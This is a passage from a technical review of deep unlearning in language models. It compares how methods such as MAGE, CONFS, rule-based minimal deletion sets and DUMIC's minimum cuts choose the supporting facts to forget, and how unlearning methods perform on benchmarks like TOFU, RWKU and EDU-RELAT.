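where $n(v)$ is the number of responses that mention $v$. Li and colleagues use ten responses and retain entities that appear in at least two or three of them, depending on the benchmark. The idea is that a model repeats what it has memorised, while its inventions vary. MAGE then asks how each retained entity relates to the person, and goes two or three hops out in this way. An edge from $u$ to $v$ has the weight

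$$w(u,v)=\frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'}c(u,v')},$$

where $c(u,v)$ counts how often $v$ came up in responses about $u$. Suppose that ten responses about Camila mention Xavier eight times, Wyatt four times and Daniel four times. Xavier's score is 0.8, and the other two score 0.4. The edges from Camila to the three have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

These edges have no relation labels. The graph records that Xavier comes up in the model's output about Camila, but not that he is her husband, so a developer cannot apply logical rules to it or tell which paths support a particular fact.

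MAGE turns the graph into training examples by taking random walks that start from the target. The probability of stepping from $u$ to $v$ is

$$p(v\mid u)\propto w(u,v)\left(\frac{1}{1+\text{vis}(v)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\text{vis}(v)$ is the number of earlier visits to $v$, and $\alpha$, which Li and colleagues set to 1, controls how strongly the walk avoids places it has been. The first walk from Camila goes to Xavier half of the time. If it does, his weight halves to 0.25, and the next walk is equally likely to go to any of the three. MAGE discards walks whose average edge weight is below 0.3. This works against people about whom the model recalls many different things. If ten entities come up equally often, each first edge has a weight of only 0.1, and a walk of two edges survives only if the second has a weight of at least 0.5.

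For each pair of neighbouring entities on a walk, the model writes one sentence that links them to the target and then turns it into a question and answer. In Li and colleagues' example, the question is which artist released *Blank Space* in 2014 and the answer is Taylor Swift. Training on this suppresses her name as an answer, but the model may still supply the same fact when a question starts from her name. However, the prompt they print has the model put the target's name in the question, so it is unclear which direction most of their examples cover.

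MAGE also builds a neighbour set to use as retain data, from walks that start at entities close to the target and never pass through it. This would be dangerous for a request to forget a single fact, such as that Wyatt is Camila's child. "Wyatt's father is Xavier" doesn't mention Camila, so it could end up in the retain data even though it helps reveal that fact.

Li and colleagues tested MAGE on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, and scored Llama-2-7B by how much of the correct answer its answer contained. With negative preference optimisation and no neighbour set, the score on the target people fell from 0.678 to 0.330. But the score on closely related facts that the model should have kept also fell, from 0.690 to 0.404, and its score on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, fell from 0.406 to 0.166. Questions that GPT-4o wrote from Wikipedia pages for an earlier benchmark gave similar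 results, with 0.369 on the targets and 0.453 on the related facts. With gradient ascent and the neighbour set, the model kept more of the related facts (0.584) but also more of the targets (0.486).

They also used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors whose profiles the model learns in advance. With gradient ascent, MAGE's examples cut the average probability of the correct answers from 0.995 to 0.149, and the benchmark's own questions cut it to 0.035. MAGE's examples did less harm to what the model knew about the other invented authors, where a combined score fell from 0.713 to 0.445, compared with 0.191 for the benchmark's questions. But they did more harm to knowledge further from the targets. The score for real authors fell from 0.167 to 0.005 and the score for world facts from 0.051 to 0.002, while neither fell with the benchmark's questions. Li and colleagues conclude that MAGE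 preserves overall utility. The benchmark's overall measure partly supports this, since it fell from 0.628 to 0.516 with MAGE's examples and to 0.331 with the benchmark's questions, but the scores for real authors and world facts do not.

For one invented author, MAGE recovered the place of birth, a literary prize, the genre and several book titles. It also produced titles that do not exist and a wrong year of birth alongside the right one. It missed the author's gender and the parents' occupations, although asking the model directly for questions and answers revealed the occupations. A method that builds its graph from named things easily overlooks facts such as "Camila is a nurse".

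Building a graph took an average of 88 rounds of questions for each person in RWKU and 14 for each author in TOFU. Each round had up to ten queries, so the average was at most about 880 queries per person and 140 per author.

### Facts left out and facts the model never knew

A bad graph can cause the forget set to omit facts that the model holds or include facts that it never learned. *Confess What You Know* calls both errors forget-set misalignment and measures the effect of each using 20 of TOFU's invented authors.

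For each author, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B on ten questions and answers and held back five others. They then ran gradient ascent on two forget sets. One contained five of the ten facts the model had learned, and the other contained the same five plus the five it had never seen. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Facts tested | Before | Five learned facts | Five learned and five unknown |
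|---|---|---|---|
| Learned and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Learned but left out | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the first forget set, the model forgot the omitted facts only slightly more than facts about other people. Most of that loss was therefore general damage, with little of it caused specifically by forgetting the other half of what the model knew about the author. Adding the unknown facts barely improved the forgetting of the five learned facts, but it damaged the model's knowledge of other authors much more.

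The researchers explain the difference with gradients. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set, and $g_R$ the gradient on the facts to be kept. A step of gradient ascent of size $\eta$ raises the loss on the kept facts by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle g_F,g_R\rangle .$$

The inner product $\langle g_F,g_R\rangle$ is large when the change that makes the model forget the forget set also makes it forget the retain set. Since $g_F$ is an average over the forget set, the researchers could separate the contributions of learned and unknown facts, and they found that the unknown facts caused most of the damage. Part of a learned fact's gradient is specific to that fact, but an unknown fact has no memory to remove, so training on it changes parameters that many other answers share.

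Negative preference optimisation does not avoid this problem. It weakens its push against an answer only as the answer's probability falls from its original value, so at first it pushes just as hard against an answer the model never knew as against one it knew well.

*Confess What You Know* also compares three ways of building a forget set without access to the training data. In the set built by simple free recall, the model had not learned 91% of the facts, and unlearning raised the loss on the kept facts by 3.53, from 0.45. In a set built in the style of RWKU, 68% of the facts were unknown to the model, and the loss rose by 0.31. In the set built with the paper's own method, CONFS, 54% were unknown, and the loss rose by 0.11. The sets also differ in other ways, including size, so the unknown facts may not explain the whole difference in loss.

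These results seem to conflict with a test by Li and colleagues. They had GPT-4 mark each of MAGE's questions and answers about famous people as correct or incorrect, then varied the share of correct ones from none to all. This made little difference to the unlearning. But the model may have learned some of the false statements in training and repeat them every time. Developers choosing facts for the forget set should therefore check whether the model holds them rather than whether they are true.

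CONFS does this by testing consistency. It prompts the model five times for everything it remembers about a person, and GPT-4o splits the answers into triples. CONFS then asks about details that may be missing, such as the year a book came out. Finally, it turns each fact into a question, has the model answer it five times, and drops the fact if the answers tend to contradict it. For the 20 authors, this last step reduced the forget set from 757 questions to 300. The share of questions that matched a training fact rose from 23% to 43%, while the share of training facts covered stayed at about 38%. The whole process took about four minutes per author.

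Both percentages are probably too low, because the benchmark often puts several facts into one answer and the researchers counted a match only if a single CONFS question covered the whole answer. Even so, the set clearly leaves out some of what the model learned. More sampling, or a list of relation types to ask about, might recover some of the missing facts.

If a graph of supporting facts omits a fact the model knows, the developer may leave a path to the target open. Including a fact the model doesn't know can make the graph show a path the model doesn't have, and the developer may then delete a fact to break it. DUMIC is especially prone to the second error because it prefers to delete the facts the model holds least firmly, which are the ones the model is most likely not to know.

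## Choosing facts by logical rules

A knowledge graph shows which facts the model holds, but not which of them together imply the target fact. Wu and colleagues add logical rules under which certain facts imply another. Given these rules, a computer can check whether the target still follows from the facts the model retains, and work out which facts to delete so that it doesn't.

### Rules and the deductive closure

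A rule has one or more premises and a conclusion. The Flores case depends on this one:

$$(x,\text{husband},y)\wedge(z,\text{father},y)\rightarrow(x,\text{child},z).$$

One rule is that if $x$'s husband is $y$ and $z$'s father is $y$, then $z$ is $x$'s child. Substituting Camila for $x$, Xavier for $y$ and Wyatt for $z$ derives the target fact, that Wyatt is Camila's child. Other rules have a single premise. For example, if Camila's husband is Xavier, then Xavier's wife is Camila.

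Let $H$ again be the facts the model holds, and let $R$ be the set of rules. The deductive closure, $\Omega(H,R)$, contains $H$ and everything that follows from it in any number of steps. To compute it, one applies every rule whose premises are present, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new appears. The process must end because 100 people and 11 kinds of family tie allow at most 110,000 triples.

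If $D$ is the set of deleted facts, deep unlearning of the target $t$ requires that

$$t\notin\Omega(H\setminus D,\,R).$$

This is the backward condition, with a fixed set of rules as the reasoner.

Deleting every fact would also meet the condition, so Wu and colleagues look for deletions that contain nothing superfluous. A minimal deletion set $D^*$ makes the target underivable, but restoring any single fact $d$ from it brings the target back:

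$$t\in\Omega\big((H\setminus D^*)\cup\{d\},\,R\big)\quad\text{for every } d\in D^*.$$

### Five facts about the Flores and Ross family

Suppose that the model holds these five facts and no others.

| Symbol | Fact | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | (Camila, child, Wyatt) | $h$ and $f$ together |
| $h$ | (Camila, husband, Xavier) | $w$ |
| $w$ | (Xavier, wife, Camila) | $h$ |
| $f$ | (Wyatt, father, Xavier) | $c$ |
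| $c$ | (Xavier, child, Wyatt) | $f$ |

Deleting $t$ and $h$ is not enough, because $h$ follows from $w$, and $t$ then follows from $h$ and $f$. Besides $t$, the developer also has to delete both versions of the marriage or both versions of the tie between Wyatt and his father. The only two minimal deletion sets are $\{t,h,w\}$ and $\{t,f,c\}$.

A minimal set can be larger than another set that also works. Suppose the model also stores the facts that Wyatt's sister is Ella and that Ella's father is Xavier, and that a rule says siblings have the same father. Deleting $t$, $f$ and $c$ is then not enough, because $f$ can be deduced from the two facts about Ella. One of those two facts must also be deleted, for a total of four. The resulting set is still minimal, since none of the four deletions can be dropped, but deleting $\{t,h,w\}$ achieves the same result with three.

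### Finding minimal deletion sets

Wu and colleagues use three algorithms, each built on the one before. The first starts with a deletion list containing only the target and checks every one-step derivation of the target. If none of a derivation's premises is on the list, the algorithm adds one at random. It repeats this for each added fact until every derivation of every listed fact has a premise on the list. In the five-fact example, it might pick $h$ from the derivation of $t$. Since $h$ follows from $w$ alone, it must then add $w$. The only derivation of $w$ uses $h$, which is already listed, so the algorithm stops with $\{t,h,w\}$.

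The algorithm works on the whole closure, so its list may include facts that the model could derive but doesn't hold. If the model held $w$ but not $h$, the search would still pass through $h$ to reach $w$. At the end, the algorithm removes any facts the model doesn't hold from the list, because there is nothing to delete.

This works because once every listed fact is removed from the closure, each derivation of a listed fact is missing at least one premise, so no rule can restore it. The target is on the list, so it cannot be derived from the remaining facts.

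But the list may be longer than necessary. Suppose there is another rule that a husband's child is also the wife's child, so that $t$ also follows from $h$ and $c$. The algorithm might pick $f$ from the first derivation of $t$ and $h$ from the second. It then has to add $c$ because of $f$, and $w$ because of $h$, and ends up deleting all five facts.

The second algorithm prunes the list by putting facts back one at a time, leaving each in the model if the target remains underivable. Here it can restore $f$ and then $c$, since neither helps derive the target without the marriage. Adding facts never makes a derivable conclusion underivable, so when the algorithm can restore no single fact, it cannot restore any group either, and the result is minimal. If it had started with $h$ and $w$, it would have ended at the other minimal set.

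Since the outcome depends on random choices, the third algorithm repeats the first two with different random seeds and collects the distinct results. On the invented families, it found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts. It may still miss some because it is not guaranteed to try every useful combination of choices.

### Scoring what a model has forgotten

Wu and colleagues developed these algorithms to evaluate unlearning, so they need many minimal sets. A model that has forgotten both versions of the marriage fact should not score lower for remembering Wyatt's father. They therefore compare what the model has forgotten with the closest minimal set.

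Let $F$ be the facts that the model no longer gives after training. This can differ from the forget set, because training may fail on some listed facts and damage others. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the collection of minimal deletion sets. Recall (other papers on unlearning use the word differently) is the largest share of any minimal set that the model has forgotten:

$$\text{Recall}=\max_{D^*\in\mathcal{M}}\frac{|F\cap D^*|}{|D^*|}.$$

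Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{|H\setminus(F\cup D^*)|}{|H\setminus D^*|}.$$

For the five-fact example, the scores are as follows.

| Facts the model has forgotten | Recall | Accuracy | Can someone still derive the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| $t,h$ | 2/3 | 1 | Yes |
| $t,h,f$ | 2/3 | 1/2 | Yes |
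| $t,h,w$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| All five | 1 | 0 | No |

In the second row, Camila has gained no protection against anyone who can combine the remaining facts, even though two thirds of the work is done with no damage. In the third row, the model has forgotten three of the five facts, but the other two still reveal the target.

If recall is below 1, the target can still be derived, because preventing this would require forgetting an entire minimal set, which would make recall 1. Wu and colleagues nevertheless report their main results at a recall of at least 0.8. At that threshold, the model must forget every fact in a minimal set of up to four, but it can retain two facts from a set of eleven. Their estimate of recall can also be too low, because the model may have forgotten a minimal set that the third algorithm never found. Computing the closure of the remaining facts avoids both problems when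 the only question is whether the target can still be derived.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

A developer choosing a forget set usually wants the smallest deletion, or at least a small one. A group of held facts is a support if the target follows from the whole group but not from any smaller part of it. The five-fact example has five supports: $\{t\}$, $\{h,f\}$, $\{h,c\}$, $\{w,f\}$ and $\{w,c\}$. A deletion works if it contains at least one fact from each support. Wang and colleagues impose the same condition on the supporting paths they consider.

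This is the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard even if every support has only two facts. That means no known method solves every case without the running time growing explosively with the size of the problem. The difficulty comes from facts that belong to several supports, because the best choice for one support then depends on the choices made for the others.

The number of supports can also grow exponentially with the number of facts in a derivation. The marriage and the tie to the father are each stored in two directions, which gives four combinations. A derivation that needs ten facts, each stored in two directions, has 1,024 combinations.

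If every path between two people in the graph counted as a support, the problem would reduce to finding a minimum cut, which computers can do quickly. Logical rules accept only some paths, so this method does not generally work. The algorithms of Wu and colleagues avoid the hard problem by finding minimal sets, which are not necessarily the smallest.

### The same problem in databases

Database researchers have studied a closely related problem, deletion propagation, since 1982, as Makhija and Gatterbauer recount in *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?* (2024). A database stores source tables, and a query combines them into a table called a view. Deletion propagation looks for the source rows to delete in order to remove an unwanted row from the view. In unlearning, the facts the model holds correspond to the source rows, the rules to the query, and the target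 to the unwanted row. But the model usually holds the target as well, so the developer also has to delete it directly.

Suppose one table lists women with their husbands and another lists children with their fathers. A query can match the two tables on the man's name (a join) and then drop the column with his name (a projection). The resulting view lists women with their children, much like the rule at the start of this section.

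In *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan studied how hard it is to find the best deletion for different kinds of query. *A Characterization of the Complexity of Resilience and Responsibility* (2015) summarises their results for minimising the number of deleted source rows. This problem is NP-complete for queries that combine joins with projections or with unions (which pool the results of several queries). It is solvable in polynomial time for queries that only filter and join, and for those that use filters, projections and unions without joins.

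Family rules need joins because they combine facts about different people, projections because the conclusion omits the person in the middle, and unions because several rules can lead to the same conclusion. They therefore fall in the hard class, though not every case in that class is hard. For example, with only the husband-and-father rule, each man who could link Camila to Wyatt contributes a separate pair of facts, so the smallest possible deletion removes one fact from each pair.

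Later work narrows down which queries are hard. For a single target, the problem is to find the query's resilience, the smallest number of source rows that must be removed to change a yes-or-no query's answer from yes to no. *New Results for the Complexity of Resilience for Binary Conjunctive Queries* (2019) describes a structure called a triad that fully separates the hard queries from the easy ones, provided no query uses the same table twice. Family rules often use a table twice. Finding a grandparent, for instance, means looking up a parent and then that parent's parent. Makhija and Gatterbauer describe such queries as notoriously difficult to analyse, with some questions open for over a decade.

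#### Counting what else is lost

Database researchers distinguish two kinds of side effects from deletion. Source side effects are the rows deleted from the source, and view side effects are the rows that disappear from the view besides the one meant to be removed. Suppose that Xavier has three children, and that a database with only the two tables above lists all three as Camila's. Deleting the row that names Xavier as Wyatt's father removes only Wyatt from Camila's children, while deleting the marriage removes all three. Both options delete one source row, but deleting the marriage also has two view side effects.

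Wu and colleagues' accuracy score does not reflect this difference. It covers only facts that the model held before unlearning, so it does not measure the loss of conclusions that people could have drawn from them. Minimising view side effects is no easier in general. *Aggregated Deletion Propagation for Counting Conjunctive Query Answers* (2020) credits Kimelfeld, Vondrak and Williams with classifying queries by how hard this problem is for them. Some queries have a fast exact solution, some have a fast solution within a constant factor of the best, and others are hard even to approximate well.

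#### Solving it as an integer program

Makhija and Gatterbauer express all these variants as integer linear programs, in which a solver picks whole numbers that minimise a sum subject to linear constraints. For unlearning one target, the simplest such program has a variable $x_d$ for each held fact $d$, which is 1 if the developer deletes the fact and 0 if not:

$$\min\sum_{d\in H}x_d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{d\in S}x_d\ge 1\ \text{ for every support } S,\qquad x_d\in\{0,1\}.$$

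Solving integer programs is NP-hard, but commercial and free solvers are often fast. They first allow fractions, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the answer. If they find a whole-number solution that matches the bound, they can stop. In the five-fact example, the bound is 3, and deleting $t$, $h$ and $w$ matches it. The bound isn't always attainable. If any two of three facts reveal a target, setting each variable to one half gives a bound of 1.5, but protecting the target requires deleting two of the facts.

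Makhija and Gatterbauer prove that, with the right formulation, solvers finish in polynomial time on every kind of query already known to be easy, without first checking whether the query is easy. In one experiment, their formulation took under 20 seconds, while a more obvious one took over three hours.

Their queries have a fixed number of steps, but inverse rules can derive the same facts from each other endlessly. A developer would have to limit the length of the derivations and list the supports within that limit. This looks manageable for a few hundred facts about a family, and it would give the smallest deletion for those supports, which the random search cannot guarantee.

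### The test on invented families

Wu and colleagues tested existing unlearning methods on EDU-RELAT, their dataset of invented families. It has 400 facts about family ties, 300 biographical facts (everyone's birth year, birthplace and job) and 48 rules. The families span four generations, with one to four children per couple. The researchers trained GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion), Llama-2-7B (7 billion) and Llama-3-8B (8 billion) on the facts until the models had memorised them.

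For each of their 55 targets, five from each of the eleven family relations, the researchers tried four methods. Two were gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. The others begin by training a copy of the model on the target until it overfits, meaning that it has learned the target excessively well. The task vector method takes the change in parameters that this caused and moves the original model in the opposite direction:

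$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}}-\theta_{\text{original}}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The method called Who's Harry Potter leaves the parameters alone and lowers the probability of each word that the overfitted copy favours more than the original does.

Wu and colleagues ran each method at several strengths. The table shows the average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

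| Method | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, the model lost 23% of the facts it should have kept. That is roughly 160 of the dataset's 700 facts, lost to remove one. When the researchers instead required an accuracy of at least 0.8, gradient ascent reached a recall of 0.75 on Llama-2-7B and 0.73 on Llama-3-8B. Negative preference optimisation reached 0.70 and 0.44 respectively.

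Who's Harry Potter did so badly because it only affects words whose probability went up in the overfitted copy, and these include few of the words that express the supporting facts. Raising $\alpha$ as high as a hundred million did not help.

Unlearning did the most damage to facts close to the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 on the biographical facts but was only about 0.6 on the family facts. The overall accuracy therefore understates the damage to facts about Camila's relatives. Forgetting only the target was easier, since gradient ascent did it without a significant loss of accuracy.

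Wu and colleagues never trained a model on a forget set chosen by rules, so these results give little evidence about how well one would work. All four methods trained on the target alone. Recall rose only when the training was strong enough to affect supporting facts, and it then affected many other facts as well. The experiment shows that training harder on one fact is a poor way to remove the facts that imply it. It does not test whether training on, say, all three facts in $\{t,h,w\}$ would remove them with less effect on other facts.

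The methods also had no retain term, which might have saved some of the lost facts. For gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, the researchers tried only five or six training lengths, each double the one before, so a length in between might have given a better balance.

The larger models did better with every method except Who's Harry Potter. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models capture the relations between facts better, but they did not test this, and the four models differ in much more than size. The 2024 study tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, so its figures are a poor guide to current models. A later version of the paper adds real facts from MQuAKE, with one-step deductions, and again reports that the methods either leave the target deducible or remove too many unrelated facts.

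### What the rules leave out

The guarantee that nobody can derive the target holds only for the listed rules. If a rule is missing, the algorithms do not account for any derivation that uses it, and the model gets a perfect recall score even though the target can still be derived.

EDU-RELAT contains clues that its rules cannot use. Children in the dataset take their father's surname, so the name "Wyatt Ross" suggests that his father is a Ross. A child's year of birth depends on the mother's, and children are usually born in the same state as a parent. Someone who knows that Camila is married to Xavier Ross could use these clues to guess that Wyatt is their son, even after the model has forgotten who Wyatt's father is. The dataset does not record surnames as triples, so the rules cannot refer to them. The accuracy score also counts birth years and birthplaces as facts to keep, even when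 they help someone guess a forgotten fact.

Each rule added to be safe can create new derivations, and each of those may require another deletion. Even with the existing rules, deeply unlearning one fact in EDU-RELAT can mean removing more than ten. Also, few rules about real people hold without exception. If each step in a derivation is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all the steps in a five-step derivation are right only about 59% of the time. The deductive closure does not record this difference in certainty between five-step and one-step conclusions, so the developer may delete facts worth keeping to block a weak guess. Excluding every rule with exceptions would fail to block strong guesses.

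Finally, the method scores all minimal sets equally. Forgetting $\{t,h,w\}$ and forgetting $\{t,f,c\}$ both get the full score, although one removes a marriage from the model's knowledge and the other removes the identity of a boy's father. A minimal set of three facts also scores the same as a minimal set of twelve. The integer program above does choose the smaller set, and it could also account for each fact's value if the developer multiplied each $x_d$ by a weight.

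## Cutting the supporting paths at least cost

A developer who assigns a penalty to deleting each fact can look for the deletion with the lowest total penalty instead of the one with the fewest facts. DUMIC, the method of Wang and colleagues, does this without logical rules. Its search has already produced the target's supporting subgraph, and a language model has checked that each path in it supports the target. DUMIC must now choose which facts to delete from the subgraph so that every path loses at least one.

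DUMIC sets the price of deleting a fact at the model's calibrated confidence in it, so a fact held with a confidence of 0.95 costs 0.95. Confidence serves here as a stand-in for the knowledge lost, which makes the method spare the facts that the model holds most firmly. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the collection of all cuts, meaning sets of facts whose removal breaks every path in the subgraph from the target's subject to its object. If $u(d)$ is the confidence in fact $d$, DUMIC finds

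$$C^*=\arg\min_{C\in\mathcal{K}}\sum_{d\in C}u(d).$$

This least-cost set is a minimum cut. The subgraph leaves out the target, so DUMIC adds the target to $C^*$ to complete the forget set.

### Ron, Ginny and their parents

Take the target (Ron, sibling of, Ginny), and suppose that the search found one supporting path through each parent, with these confidences.

| Path | Ron's tie to the parent | The parent's tie to Ginny |
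|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Through Molly | 0.95 | 0.7 |

Breaking both paths means deleting one fact from each row, which can be done in four ways. Deleting both of Ron's ties costs 1.85. Deleting Ron's tie to Arthur and Molly's tie to Ginny costs 1.6, and deleting Ron's tie to Molly and Arthur's tie to Ginny costs 1.75. The lowest-cost option is to delete both parents' ties to Ginny, for $0.8+0.7=1.5$. The forget set then contains the target and two of the four supporting facts. The model should still know who Ron's parents are, but not Ginny's.

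The developer also has to add the inverses of the deleted facts to the forget set. DUMIC searches from Ron towards Ginny, so its subgraph contains (Arthur, father of, Ginny) but need not contain (Ginny, daughter of, Arthur), which points the other way.

### Why one pair of nodes is easy

Finding the smallest deletion is NP-hard when any group of facts can support the target. It becomes easy when the supports are all the paths between two nodes, because it can be solved without listing the paths. Each division of the entities into a subject's side and an object's side defines a cut, which consists of the facts that lead from the subject's side to the object's side. The problem is then to find the division with the smallest cut.

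We can find the cut with the lowest total cost by treating each fact as a water pipe whose capacity is its cost. All the water that flows from Ron to Ginny must cross every cut, so the flow can't exceed the total capacity of any cut. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, from the 1950s, the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the lowest-capacity cut. An algorithm can therefore look for a route with spare capacity, fill it, and repeat, rerouting earlier flow where that helps, until no such route remains. In the example, 0.8 flows through Arthur and 0.7 through Molly, for a total of 1.5, so no cut can have a total cost below 1.5. The pipes into Ginny are full, while those from Ron to his parents have spare capacity, so the cut consists of the two full pipes.

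Chen, Kyng and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time*, gave an algorithm whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of edges. DUMIC hardly needs it, because on Qwen3.5-27B it kept about 20 paths per target. Much older algorithms are fast enough for that, and the search takes most of the time. But the speed depends on having only one pair of nodes to separate. Separating three nodes from one another is already NP-hard in general graphs, as *Multicut Problems in Almost-Planar Graphs* (2025) recounts.

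### The test on two models

Wang and colleagues compared three forget sets for the 100 Harry Potter targets. The first contained only the targets. The second added the cut, for a total of 236 facts for Qwen3.5-27B and 232 for Gemma4-31B. The third contained the targets and every fact in the supporting subgraphs, for totals of 616 and 639. The cut contained about a quarter of the supporting facts, or fewer than 1.4 per target. That is fewer per target than in the Weasley example, probably because many targets share supporting facts or support each other.

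The researchers report two main scores, effectiveness and local consistency. Effectiveness is an average over the supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the share of confidence that its least certain fact has lost. Local consistency is the share of questions about other facts within three hops of a target that the model answers as it did before.

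They trained with five methods: gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), each with and without a retain term, and SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that needs no copy of the original model. The table shows effectiveness followed by local consistency for four of them. It omits NPO without a retain term, which gave results close to those of plain gradient ascent.

| Model and method | Targets only | Targets and cut | Targets and whole subgraph |
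|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 / 0.885 | 0.926 / 0.745 | 0.963 / 0.707 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 / 0.854 | 0.905 / 0.780 | 0.946 / 0.652 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 0.839 / 0.873 | 0.936 / 0.781 | 0.937 / 0.742 |
| NPO, retain term | 0.555 / 0.948 | 0.883 / 0.891 | 0.947 / 0.613 |
| **Gemma4-31B** | | | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.552 / 0.888 | 0.690 / 0.905 | 1.000 / 0.000 |
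| SimNPO | 0.419 / 0.898 | 0.687 / 0.905 | 0.809 / 0.790 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 0.107 / 0.976 | 0.491 / 0.948 | 0.208 / 0.940 |
| NPO, retain term | 0.387 / 0.926 | 0.583 / 0.844 | 0.999 / 0.196 |

On Qwen, the cut is a good compromise. Averaged over all five methods, effectiveness was 0.76 with the targets alone, 0.92 with the cut and 0.95 with the whole subgraph. Local consistency was 0.89, 0.79 and 0.67, in the same order. The cut achieved about four fifths of the whole subgraph's gain in effectiveness with less than half of its loss in local consistency. NPO with a retain term did best, gaining 0.328 in effectiveness and losing only 0.057 in local consistency.

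Gemma's results are harder to interpret. Gradient ascent on the whole subgraph achieved perfect effectiveness because it ruined the model, and a model that gets everything wrong also fails on every supporting path. It changed its answer to every neighbouring question, which even random guessing would not do, and its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 0.814 to zero. It still scored 0.738 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 0.760 before. MMLU ranks the given answers by probability, so a model can do well on it without being able to write a usable reply.

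The amount of training may explain this collapse better than the choice of facts. Wang and colleagues trained for up to five passes over each forget set and kept the model from the last pass that left accuracy on a separate set of questions above 0.8, or from the best pass if none did. For gradient ascent on Gemma, they kept the model from the second pass with the targets alone, but from the first pass with the larger sets. These models had trained on 200 examples with the targets alone, 232 with the cut, and 639 with the whole subgraph. Plain gradient ascent does more damage with every step, so a run three times as long could well ruin a model whatever facts the set contained.

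SimNPO and NPO with a retain term ran for all five passes with every forget set. With SimNPO, the cut raised Gemma's effectiveness from 0.419 to 0.687 without lowering local consistency. With NPO and a retain term, the gain was smaller and local consistency fell from 0.926 to 0.844, but it fell to 0.196 when the forget set was the whole subgraph.

With gradient ascent and a retain term, the cut was more than twice as effective on Gemma as the whole subgraph, which contains every fact in the cut. This result is hard to explain by the choice of facts, and the researchers do not explain it. Variation between runs may have contributed to it and to some of the other differences on Gemma.

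Stopping earlier would probably have given the cut a better balance between forgetting and local consistency. On Qwen, most of the forgetting happened in the first two or three passes. For example, SimNPO's effectiveness rose from about 0.68 after the first pass to about 0.88 after the second. Local consistency kept falling in later passes. With gradient ascent, it fell from about 0.92 after the first pass to about 0.74 after the fifth.

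### How much of the gain comes from more training

The cut more than doubles the forget set, so some of its effect could come from training on more examples. To check this, Wang and colleagues enlarged Qwen's target-only set to 236 examples and trained on it for the same five passes. The table again lists effectiveness, then local consistency.

| Method | Targets only, 236 examples | Targets and cut, 236 examples |
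|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.871 / 0.857 | 0.926 / 0.745 |
| NPO | 0.893 / 0.870 | 0.926 / 0.777 |
| SimNPO | 0.869 / 0.817 | 0.905 / 0.780 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 0.871 / 0.863 | 0.936 / 0.781 |
| NPO, retain term | 0.716 / 0.924 | 0.883 / 0.891 |

With every method, the cut was still more effective, by 0.033 to 0.167, but local consistency was lower. With plain gradient ascent, the cut raised effectiveness by 0.055 and lowered local consistency by 0.112, which many developers would consider a bad tradeoff.

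Comparing these figures with the original runs shows the effect of the extra examples alone. On Qwen, enlarging the target-only set without adding supporting facts raised average effectiveness from 0.76 to 0.84, which is over half of the cut's apparent advantage (the cut reached 0.92), and lowered local consistency only from 0.89 to 0.87.

A more informative control would have been 136 supporting facts picked at random from the subgraphs. Without it, the experiment shows that adding supporting facts helps, but not that a minimum cut picks better ones than random selection does.

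### Training only a small part of the model

The results so far come from training all of a model's parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper technique that freezes a layer's original weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to them:

$$W=W_0+BA.$$

With LoRA, target-only unlearning on Qwen barely touched the supporting paths, and the cut made a larger difference.

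| Method | Effectiveness, targets only | Effectiveness, cut | Local consistency, targets only | Local consistency, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.109 | 0.789 | 0.923 | 0.730 |
| NPO | −0.168 | 0.337 | 0.935 | 0.914 |
| SimNPO | 0.083 | 0.141 | 0.924 | 0.944 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | −0.643 | 0.548 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
| NPO, retain term | −0.377 | −0.051 | 0.962 | 0.957 |

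A negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting paths overall. Gradient ascent gave the best score with the cut, but it lowered the model's score on the reasoning tasks from 0.900 to 0.622. Adding a retain term raised effectiveness by 1.191 with little loss of local consistency.

These runs are the best evidence for including supporting facts in the forget set. With full training, forgetting the targets also damaged many of the facts around them, and that damage improved the score. LoRA caused less of this damage, so the model kept most supporting facts unless they were in the forget set.

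The cut was still much less effective with LoRA than with full training, averaging 0.35 against 0.92. *DualOptim+* (2026) found that the gap between the two kinds of training widens as the forget set grows, and attributes this to the limited room for change in LoRA's small matrices. A method that more than doubles the forget set may run into that limit. But LoRA was more effective than full training when Wei and colleagues used NPO to remove facts from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, training on sentences. It scored 0.244 on their own measure of effectiveness, against 0.058 for full training.

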